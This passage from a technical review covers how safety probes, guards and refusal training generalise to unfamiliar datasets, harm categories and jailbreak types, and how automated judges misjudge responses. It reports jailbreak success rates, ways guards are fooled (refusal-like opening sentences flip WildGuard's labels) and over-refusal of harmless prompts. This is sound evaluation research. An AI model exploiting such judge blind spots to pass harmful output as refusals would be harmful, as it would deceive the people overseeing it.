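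Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Using the final-layer hidden states, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The shortcut was therefore available to the malicious-prompt probe, but this result doesn't show that the probe used it. Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation for the gap, because it averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts.

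Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given prompt, in the hope that each feature represents one concept. A probe trained on these features has a coefficient $w_j$ for each feature $j$. If $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the coefficient after retraining without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

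$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature's coefficient is 2.0 with all the data, 1.8 without Enron emails, and 0.1 without Mosscap. Its retention is 0.05 (0.1 divided by 2.0), because nearly all its apparent value came from Mosscap. Fomin classed features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients in Llama, and 22 of 50 in Gemma. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the Llama count from 7 to 28.

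A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool output, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its coefficient when that dataset is removed. When Fomin deleted the 14 Llama shortcuts, the average AUC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Retention is useful for finding suspicious features, but it doesn't explain the gap.

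Seven attempted remedies failed to close the gap:

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the probe so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
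| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Deleting the shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The most informative failed remedy was removing the directions that identify a dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a dataset of malicious emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on a dataset of attacks through tools, while removing random directions made almost no difference overall. The signals that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify a malicious prompt. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better versions might be more effective.

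Later studies found similar drops. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested five probe designs on 29 datasets, and AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 on held-out datasets. Most of the variation came from which dataset they held out. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), which covers seven benchmarks and nine models, reports that the train-test split also affected which probe looked best. When training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks, probes with a carefully fitted boundary at each layer did better than simpler probes based on the average hidden state of each class. With whole benchmarks held out, both kinds had an AUC of 0.889.

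### What the probes learned, and what helped

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme failure in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, using seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98% accurate on test prompts from the same two datasets. On two unfamiliar malicious datasets, they caught 0% to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They labelled 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts correctly, so their main error was labelling unfamiliar malicious prompts as harmless.

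Training on more datasets probably helps. With Llama-3.1-8B, these probes caught at most 29.0% of HarmBench and 41.7% of AdvBench, while Fomin's, trained on 16 datasets, caught 42.8% and 90.8%. The two studies also used different classifiers, which may explain some of the difference.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded the prompts to change their structure as well, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the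 original random splits, so doing well on those splits required almost no understanding of harm.

The data is part of the cause. If harmful requests come from one source and ordinary instructions from another, a classifier can separate them by style alone, without learning what makes a request harmful. A language model trained on a refusal dataset built the same way could learn the same shortcut.

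In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in the words that determine the label. For instance, they paired a request about printing passable banknotes with a harmless one about printing stage money. They also tracked words that kept appearing on only one side and used them on the other side in later pairs. Probes came close to the maximum AUC on several public datasets after only 32 labelled examples, but on minimal pairs of true and false statements the probes began near chance and needed far more examples to do well. Minimal pairs don't replace held-out sources, however, since all the pairs may still share a writer and a style.

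David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve the probe instead of the data. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and took the hidden state at the end of that instruction. They tested this on 13 benchmarks, leaving out one at a time. To avoid the problem with single-class datasets, they compared the malicious prompts in each of nine benchmarks with the same pool of harmless ones. The average changes in AUC, in points, were:

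| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Classify the input as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones, so most of the gain came from asking for a classification at all. Naming the real classes helped mainly when the probe was allowed very few false alarms. The malicious-or-benign instruction helped most on datasets where the probe had been weak, such as HarmBench, where Llama's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The starting AUC of 0.81 suggests that the 42.8% detection rate in Fomin's earlier study was partly due to the threshold, because a probe can rank HarmBench prompts fairly well and still score most of them below its threshold. David and Fomin don't claim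 to have closed the gap between random and held-out tests.

### A held-out dataset test of refusals

These failures may not carry over to refusal, because probes, like Linjordet and Balog's small networks, learn their task from scratch. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested a model's own responses. Its system uses probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B is about to give a harmful answer. When they predict that it is, the system switches on a "refusal head", a set of extra weights in the output layer that makes refusal more likely. The researchers trained the refusal head on harmful requests from one or both of two benchmarks and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from each.

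| Training data for the refusal head | Compliance on SORRY-Bench | Compliance on TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal head | 58.1% | 19.2% |
| SORRY-Bench only | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| TrustLLM only | 29.6% | 9.9% |
| Both | 6.6% | 7.6% |

Training on either benchmark increased refusal on the other, but the size of the effect depended on which one was held out. Training on TrustLLM halved compliance on SORRY-Bench, though training on SORRY-Bench itself reduced it much further. The head trained on SORRY-Bench did slightly better on TrustLLM than the head trained on TrustLLM. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because SORRY-Bench covers a wider range of harmful requests.

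The test may not be fully held out, because the researchers describe restricting the training data only for the refusal head. The probes that switch it on may have been trained on both benchmarks, including the one used for testing. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal, so the better scores could have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

### Holding out a harm category

Holding out a dataset may leave a very similar one in training. Fomin checked for this with leave-one-category-out testing, which removes all the datasets of one kind at once. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and the probe labelled 71.1% of their prompts correctly when each was held out alone, but only 44.6% when both were held out. Removing more related data doesn't always make a test harder, though. Accuracy on jailbreaks and prompt injections fell by a percentage point or less, and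 accuracy on one dataset of malicious emails rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also held out.

Harm categories such as fraud or self-harm are harder to separate, because one prompt can belong to several. A request for malware that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy. If it is labelled only as malware, a tester who holds out the privacy category will still train the model on it. Good performance on the held-out privacy prompts might then come from training on requests like this one.

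Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, had to deal with this overlap. To use category X for training and category Y for testing, they took five steps:

1. A judge model gave every AdvBench prompt all the category labels that applied to it.
2. They kept the prompts labelled X but not Y.
3. They read the remaining prompts to make sure that none belonged to Y.
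4. From a second dataset, they took the prompts in category Y and removed by hand any that also belonged to X.
5. They ran the experiment only if at least 50 training prompts remained.

Researchers found the weights that contributed most to harmful responses in one category, set them to zero, and measured harmful responses in another category. They did this without refusal training, under a jailbreak that disabled refusal and started the harmful answer for the model. In three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, zeroing the weights substantially reduced harmful responses across almost all pairs of categories. For example, removing weights identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

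Different harm categories thus seem to share some of the mechanisms that produce harmful answers, even when they have no prompts in common. But this doesn't show that refusal training carries over from one category to another, because Orgad and colleagues could impair harmful responses while leaving refusal intact, and vice versa.

Removing mixed prompts makes the category test cleaner but less realistic, since real users ask for things like malware that steals personal data. A tester can keep these prompts as a separate test set, excluded from training and the main score. Removing them also shrinks the training set, so the baseline should be a model trained on an equally small set that includes the held-out category.

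### Choosing between models on unfamiliar categories

Holding out categories can also change which model looks safest. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied safety routers, which send each request to one of several language models. Evaluators usually compare a router with the best single model, and some pick that model by looking at the test results, which nobody can do before release. The resulting advantage is

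$$C=H(m_{\text{train}})-H(m_{\text{test}})$$

where $H(m)$ is the share of test requests to which model $m$ gives a harmful response, $m_{\text{train}}$ is the model that did least harm on the training requests, and $m_{\text{test}}$ is the one that did least harm on the test requests. $C$ can't be negative, because $m_{\text{test}}$ is by definition the best model on the test.

Their main data were the responses of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. When the choice was between two models, $C$ averaged 0.3 percentage points under random splits and 4.5 points with whole categories held out. With all 44 models to choose from, it was 3.0 points under random splits and 11.3 with categories held out. The safest model in some categories may therefore not be the safest in others. The estimate for 44 models is less reliable, because using scores from only one of the two judges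 reduced the 11.3 points to 1.2.

Bhatti and Vaddina also trained a classifier to predict, from a request's text, whether each model would respond harmfully. Its AUC fell from 0.856 under random splits to 0.651 with categories held out, which means that much of what it had learned was which categories each model handled badly.

Only three of the seven safety datasets met the criterion the researchers had set in advance for this effect. In two of the seven, $C$ was slightly lower with groups held out than under random splits. In the main dataset, removing the copyright category reduced the difference between the two kinds of split from 4.1 to 1.1 points for pairs of models.

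The study used existing models and did no safety training, but a developer who tries several training methods and reports only the best held-out score makes the same mistake.

### Holding out an attack type

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an early test of defences against unfamiliar attacks, examined whether a defence could adapt after its operator had seen only a few successful jailbreaks. The best defence was a guard, a separate model that screens each prompt before the main model receives it, so the main model was not trained to refuse.

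For each of six attack strategies, the researchers took as few as one successful example and had a language model write many similar attacks with different harmful goals. They then fine-tuned the guard on these attacks and on harmless prompts. One test set contained new attacks that used the same six strategies, and another contained attacks that used altered versions of them. The training set and the two test sets each used different harmful requests.

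After one example of each strategy, the success rate of attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 on the familiar strategies and more than 15 on the altered ones. Refusals of ordinary user prompts rose only slightly, though the guard had trained on harmless prompts from the same collection. Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks out of distribution, but each was a variant of a familiar strategy, so the result shows only that the defence extended to modified versions of known attacks. Testing it on an unknown attack type would require training on five strategies, testing on the sixth, and repeating this for each strategy.

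Holding out an attack type isn't enough if the same harmful requests appear in both sets. A model might refuse a request in a new disguise because it remembers the request. The tester can separate the two effects by holding out some requests as well as some attack types, which gives four test groups. In an invented example, the refusal rates might be:

| | Familiar attack type | New attack type |
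|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests | 98% | 70% |
| New requests | 94% | 45% |

This model handles new requests well in familiar disguises but does much worse with new disguises. The 70% figure would have hidden the size of that gap, because the model recognised many of the requests.

### When a held-out dataset is still familiar

Datasets with different names may contain prompts copied from the same websites, based on the same list of harms, or written by the same language model. In an audit of the 18 datasets, Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were harmless, so they could have made the probe look better at avoiding false alarms but not at catching attacks. The average similarity between text embeddings was 0.635 within datasets and 0.545 across them, a fairly small difference.

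Before training, a tester should look up how each dataset was made and treat datasets derived from one another as a single source. They should also check for duplicate or very similar examples across the training and held-out data, as with a cluster split. If a held-out dataset is as close to the training data as a random test set would be, a high score on it is weak evidence of generalisation. A held-out dataset can also differ from the training data in a way that doesn't matter, such as using a file format that no user would send.

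### Reporting each source and the worst one

A single average can hide a serious failure. These are some of the results for Fomin's main probe, with each dataset held out in turn:

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Prompts | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 10,000 | 99.6% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 90.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 10,000 | 82.6% |
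| BIPIA | Mostly instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 63.1% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 42.8% |

Across all 17 datasets, the probe labelled 81.8% of prompts correctly. HarmBench contributes so few prompts that missing all of them would have lowered this figure by less than 0.2 points. Weighting each dataset equally gives an average of 80.6%, which also hides the failure on HarmBench. The results also depend on the model. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks through tools, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the one for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

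An average can also hide a large drop on one dataset. In David and Fomin's experiment, telling Llama to read the message carefully lowered the average AUC by only 0.4 percentage points, but AUC on Mosscap fell from 0.83 to 0.63 while it rose on some other datasets.

For a refusal test, the tester should report the following for each held-out source:

- the number of harmful and harmless prompts
- the refusal rate on each kind, before and after training
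- the refusal rate when the training data include other prompts from the same source
- the typical distance to the nearest training prompt

Adding other prompts from the source to the training data works like moving half of the farthest clusters into it. If refusal is still low, unfamiliarity is probably not the main cause.

Testers should report the worst source's score beside the average, with its number of prompts. The lowest of many scores is partly due to chance, especially when sources have few prompts. If a model's true refusal rate were 80% on each of 17 sources, and the tester sampled 100 prompts from each, the worst score would be about 73% on average. HarmBench's 42.8% is far too low to explain this way. A worst score of 73% might be chance, so the tester should collect more prompts from that source before concluding that the model is especially weak there.

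## Scoring responses and estimating uncertainty

Even with well-chosen held-out prompts, a tester can report transfer that didn't happen or miss real transfer. The usual causes are a missing baseline, a one-sided set of prompts, an unreliable judge, and statistics that treat related prompts as independent.

### Comparing the model with itself

A model that refuses 85% of held-out harmful prompts after training might have refused 20% or 84% of them before, so the later rate alone doesn't measure transfer.

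The tester should give the same prompts to the model before and after training. For prompt $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the model refuses before training and 0 if it doesn't, let $b_i$ be the same after training, and let $d_i=b_i-a_i$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference over $n$ prompts:

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

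The estimated transfer is $\bar d$, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below it to two above.

In a hypothetical test of 500 harmful prompts, a model refuses 300 before training and 400 after. It switches from complying to refusing on 110 prompts and from refusing to complying on 10. The estimated transfer is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points when each prompt's before and after results are paired. Treating the two rates as coming from unrelated sets of prompts would give a standard error of 2.8 points, and matching the paired result would then take twice as many prompts. Pairing helps because the model is more likely to refuse some prompts than others both before and after training, and subtracting each prompt's before score from its after score removes that shared variation.

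Everything except the training has to stay the same, including the system instructions, the sampling settings and the judge. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that one setting, whether the model reasons before answering, could hide an effect almost completely. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same models behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Safety training could have a similarly hidden effect, so the tester should run both settings if users can choose between them.

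Two controls help in interpreting a change in scores after training. For the first, Kaplan compared two sets of responses from an unchanged model, which should differ only by chance. If they differ by three points, a three-point change after training is weak evidence that the training had an effect. Any fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses, so the second control is a model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless material.

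### Harmless prompts at the same distance

Over-refusal needs the same before-and-after comparison. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. Training on refusals of harmful political prompts raised its refusal rate on new prompts of that kind from 9.47% to 84.75%, and reduced unsafe responses on three general benchmarks from an average of 26.26% to 0.14%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that merely sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%. The apparent spread of refusal from politics to other kinds of harm may therefore partly reflect a model that refuses most prompts, harmful or not.

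López-Ávila and colleagues built 1,539 held-out pairs of prompts to examine the boundary more closely, with both prompts in a pair on the same political subject. One prompt might ask what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the other might ask for a text condemning the force's conduct as malicious. Under the experiment's policy, the model should answer the first and refuse the second.

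| Training data | Refusal of harmful prompts | Refusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without harmless counterparts | 91.88% | 32.94% |
| With 4,986 harmless counterparts | 87.72% | 4.16% |

A refusal-only test would rank the first model higher, although it refused a third of the legitimate questions. The 29-point fall in over-refusal is much larger than the difference between two random seeds, which reached 6.5 points in the researchers' stability check. The four-point loss on harmful requests is less certain because seeds differed by up to 3.1 points there, but a second model showed a similar loss.

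López-Ávila and colleagues did not run the untrained model on the pairs, so the table shows how well each trained model separates the two kinds of prompt, but not how much of that ability came from training. The pairs are also only mildly unfamiliar, because the researchers derived them from an earlier version of the program that generated the training prompts. They had not finished checking for near-copies.

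A test of distance should use harmless prompts that are about as far as the harmful ones from the nearest training prompt that the model learned to refuse. If the harmful test prompts are close to those training prompts and the harmless ones are about cooking, a model that refuses anything resembling the training prompts will score almost perfectly. The same model would wrongly refuse harmless questions about locks, poisons and passwords if they were as close to the training prompts as the harmful ones, so including such questions would reveal the problem.

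For each distance band, the tester should report the change in refusal rate on harmful prompts, the change on harmless prompts, and the first change minus the second. If a model goes from refusing 60% of harmful and 5% of harmless prompts to refusing everything, its refusal rate rises by 40 points on harmful prompts and 95 points on harmless ones. The difference is −55 points, so the model has become worse at telling the two apart.

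### Responses that vary between attempts

Chat models normally choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and comply with it a minute later. If the tester collects $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts and averages them, the variance of the overall refusal rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V+\frac{W}{K}\right)$$

where $V$ is the variance between prompts in their probability of refusal, and $W$ is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives $V=1/12$ and $W=1/6$. Two responses per prompt then reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. With 4,000 responses to spend, one response to each of 4,000 prompts gives half the variance of four responses to each of 1,000. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful when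 suitable prompts are scarce.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't solve the problem. The model then nearly always gives its most probable response, so a prompt it would refuse 60% of the time counts as always refused. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. The tester should use the setting that users will get.

Repeating one wording also doesn't show how a model responds to other wordings. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in their original English and four reworded forms, including a Chinese translation and a hypothetical question. At temperature zero, five repetitions of the original wording never changed a safety label in the two models they checked. Yet depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests it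 answered safely in the original wording drew an unsafe response in at least one other form. No form was consistently the most dangerous. Harmless prompts were about as unstable, with 6% to 18% drawing a new refusal, so rewording seems to make responses less predictable in general. To learn how a model treats a request, a tester should include several wordings and treat them as a group in the statistics.

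### What Best-of-N shows

Repeated sampling can also distinguish a model that never refuses a certain kind of prompt from one that occasionally does. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, which introduced a training method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then tested it on plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data.

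They scored the model on its most probable response and, separately, on the safest of $N$ randomly drawn responses. Under the second method, called Best-of-N, an attack succeeded only if all $N$ responses were unsafe.

| Test prompts | Attack success, one response | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
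| Requests framed as a cipher | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Requests in the past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasive stories | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

The researchers conclude that the model has enough knowledge to handle the unfamiliar attacks, but that refusal training doesn't make it use that knowledge consistently. As further evidence, they report that training the model to reason about safety before answering reduced the success rate of role-play jailbreaks on a single response from 45.5% to 4.0%, and that of persuasive stories from 92.0% to 44.0%. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning examples used in this training, so they may have taught the model something new as well as helping it use knowledge it already had.

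Best-of-64 scoring is very lenient because a model passes a prompt if any of its 64 responses is judged safe. A model with a 5% chance of refusing a prompt will refuse at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time. Judge errors also accumulate. If the judge mistakes 2% of unsafe responses for safe ones, and its errors are independent, a model that always complied would still appear to pass 73% of the prompts. A high best-of-64 score supports the modest claim that many failures on unfamiliar prompts occur because the model refuses unreliably, not because it is completely unable to refuse. It doesn't show how much of the occasional refusal came from the training, which would require running the same test on the model before training.

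Users receive one response, so the main result should be the average over all responses. Testers can also report the share of prompts on which the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which indicates how much the model might improve if it were more consistent.

### Judges with different definitions

When testers have thousands of responses to score, they usually rely on an automated judge. The crudest kind searches for refusal phrases such as "I can't help". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that such rules handle soft refusals and partial help badly. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a phrase detector labelled under 1% of responses unsafe, while a language model judge labelled 4% to 20% unsafe, depending on the model and wording.

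More capable judges can disagree because they define a successful attack differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on the same human-labelled responses. JailbreakRadar can count an attack as successful if the response provides any of the requested information, or even expresses willingness to provide it, while JailMeter requires a reasonably complete answer. On a set of 400 responses that included refusals, the best judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the response answers each one.

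Overall accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. On a second set of 330 responses with no outright refusals, JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate. But people had labelled only 73 of the responses as successful attacks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored 78%. More than a third of the responses that JailbreakBench's judge labelled successful were failures according to the human labels.

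*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results from 6,642 human labels. On a balanced sample, four safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the kind of harm. The HarmBench classifier scored as low as 45% on one model's responses to plain harmful requests, although Mu measured its accuracy at 88.3% on the first set. Much of the difference probably arises because the researchers collected human labels only for responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. Their figures therefore describe performance on hard cases and can't show how often judges miss harm that the flagging judge also missed. The researchers also found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, so adding more judges can't replace human labels.

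### Errors that change with training or distance

Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same both times. This is only partly true. Let $r$ be the true refusal rate, $q_R$ the probability that the judge correctly labels a refusal, and $q_C$ the probability that it correctly labels a compliant response. The rate the judge reports is then

$$p=q_Rr+(1-q_C)(1-r)$$

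If $q_R$ and $q_C$ stay constant, the constant part of the error cancels when measuring a change in $r$, but the measured change is still the true change multiplied by $q_R+q_C-1$. With values of 0.95 and 0.85, a real rise of 20 points is measured as 16, so transfer is underestimated.

A larger problem is that refusal training may change the error rates. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, added sentences such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses without altering the rest. At least one of three such sentences made the guard model WildGuard change its label from harmful to harmless for 37.72% of the 282 responses. Unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.71%. WildGuard's training data contain 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless, so its training did little to teach it that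 a response can start with a refusal and still be harmful. Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe responses changed their labels in only about 5% of cases, close to their rates for unrelated sentences.

Refusal training teaches a model to produce these phrases. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of harmful prompts both before and after training, but afterwards begins many compliant answers with an apology. If the share of refusals labelled correctly ($q_R$) stays at 0.95 and the share of compliant answers labelled correctly ($q_C$) falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the reported refusal rate rises from 50% to 57.5%, even though the model refuses no more often than before. Feng and colleagues found that for 51.5% of harmful responses, at least one of the three sentences made WildGuard mistake compliance for refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard to label refusals, so some of the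 refusals in the political experiment may have been compliant answers that opened like refusals.

Judge error rates can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If the safety data cover violence and the distant test prompts concern finance, judge error will rise with distance. Suppose the true refusal rate is 90% on near prompts and 50% on far ones, with $q_R$ at 0.95 for both but $q_C$ at 0.95 near and 0.80 far. The measured rates would be 86% and 57.5%, so a 40-point decline would appear as a 28.5-point decline.

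Unfamiliar prompts don't always make judging much harder. Zhou and colleagues checked a Claude model's judgments of whether responses were unsafe against those of a human annotator. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 for mixed-language prompts. These figures come from one annotator and as few as 55 responses per group, so they can't rule out a moderate decline. They also compare languages, rather than prompts at different distances from a particular training set.

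Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

$$\hat r=\frac{p+q_C-1}{q_R+q_C-1}$$

People label a sample of responses to estimate $q_R$ and $q_C$, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates. The sample can contain a different share of refusals from the full test, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. A single correction for the whole test would therefore not account for error rates that vary with distance or training.

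The tester can correct for the judge's errors by having people check responses to harmful prompts in four groups: near and far prompts, each before and after training. In each group, people could label about 100 responses that the judge called refusals and 100 that it called compliant, without seeing the judge's label or knowing which version of the model wrote them. Suppose the judge called 70% of a group refusals, and people agree with 90% of those labels but find that 5% of the "compliant" responses were also refusals. The corrected refusal rate is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 5% = 64.5%. This takes 800 labels, or about 13 hours at a minute each. With 100 labels, an observed error rate of 10% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 17%, so the final interval should include this uncertainty. Harmless prompts need a similar check, since a polite partial answer is easy to mistake for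 a refusal.

### Prompts that nearly every model refuses

A prompt is saturated if nearly every model tested handles it correctly. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited the four refusal datasets in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety benchmarks. On three of them, the 81 models tested passed between 92% and 94% of the prompts on average, which leaves little room to distinguish between models. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

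HarmBench scores varied partly for reasons other than refusal. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to some of the responses and used them to predict the rest. A model that gave each AI system separate scores for plain requests, requests with a long context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text predicted clearly better than any model with a single score. The copyright score was the most distinct, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Reproducing a song lyric depends partly on whether the system memorised it, so a system can pass such a prompt without any disposition to refuse. A tester should report copyright prompts separately, because if they were concentrated among the far prompts, a difference in memorisation could look like an effect of distance.

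The audit is limited because many of the 81 models come from the same few developers, two language models supplied the scores, and only a perfect score from both counted as a pass. The three saturated datasets might still separate weaker models.

In a before-and-after test, saturation can make transfer seem to increase, rather than decrease, with distance from the training data. If a model already refuses 95% of near prompts and 50% of far ones, training can add at most five percentage points to the near rate but up to 50 to the far rate. The tester should report the starting rates and compare near and far prompts that had similar rates before training.

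Testing only on prompts the model failed before training creates another bias. Suppose the model refuses each prompt half the time. If the tester keeps only the prompts the model complied with on the first attempt, the model will refuse about half of them on the next attempt even without training, which looks like 50 percentage points of transfer. The tester can avoid this by using one set of responses to choose the prompts and a new set of responses to those prompts to measure the baseline. Prompts the model already refused consistently are still worth keeping as a separate check that training hasn't weakened existing refusals.

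### Prompts that succeed or fail together

The standard error given earlier assumes that prompts are independent, but a model that complies with one request for a forged prescription will probably comply with others. If a test contains clusters of $m$ prompts each, and results within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

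$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

If a test has 1,000 prompts in 20 clusters of 50, and the correlation between responses within a cluster is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The test then provides as much information as about 93 independent prompts (1,000 / 10.8). If the refusal rate is 80%, the usual formula, which assumes independent prompts, gives a 95% margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 8 points.

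Writing more prompts for the same clusters barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling each cluster to 100 prompts raises it from 93 to only 96. Dividing the original 1,000 prompts among 40 clusters of 25 would raise it to 172.

Real clusters vary in size and correlation, so it is better to calculate the standard error directly from the differences. Miller's formula is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\right)^2}$$

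where the inner sum covers the prompts in cluster $c$. Errors that point the same way within a cluster add up before squaring, which increases the total. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate shift for each cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the simple version assumes the same variation between clusters throughout, while Miller's formula does not. Kaplan instead repeats the analysis many times on random selections of whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. All three methods become unreliable with few clusters, and 20 is already rather few.

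None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs, and adding more test prompts can't measure it. In their stability check, López-Ávila and colleagues changed only the random seed, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest changed by up to eight points. Testing a claim about a training method, rather than about one trained model, therefore requires several training runs.

### How averaging inflates a correlation

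To see whether transfer declines with distance, researchers often sort prompts by distance, divide them into bins, and plot the average for each bin. This makes a trend easier to see, but it also makes the correlation much larger. Suppose the part of each prompt's result that depends on distance (the signal) has a variance of 1, and everything else (the noise) has a variance of 9. If the signal is a straight-line function of distance, the correlation between distance and results for single prompts is

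$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1+9}}=0.32$$

Averaging 20 neighbouring prompts divides the noise variance by 20 if the noise is independent. It leaves the signal almost unchanged, because prompts in the same bin have similar distances. The correlation becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1+9/20}}=0.83$$

With 100 prompts per bin, the correlation would be 0.96. In the same data, distance accounts for 10% of the variation between single prompts, 69% between bins of 20, and 92% between bins of 100.

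The larger figures are correct, but they measure how closely the average follows distance, while the correlation for single prompts measures how well distance predicts the response to a particular prompt. For example, the average accuracy of Ievtushenko and colleagues' vulnerability classifier fell steeply with distance, but distance predicted its individual errors poorly.

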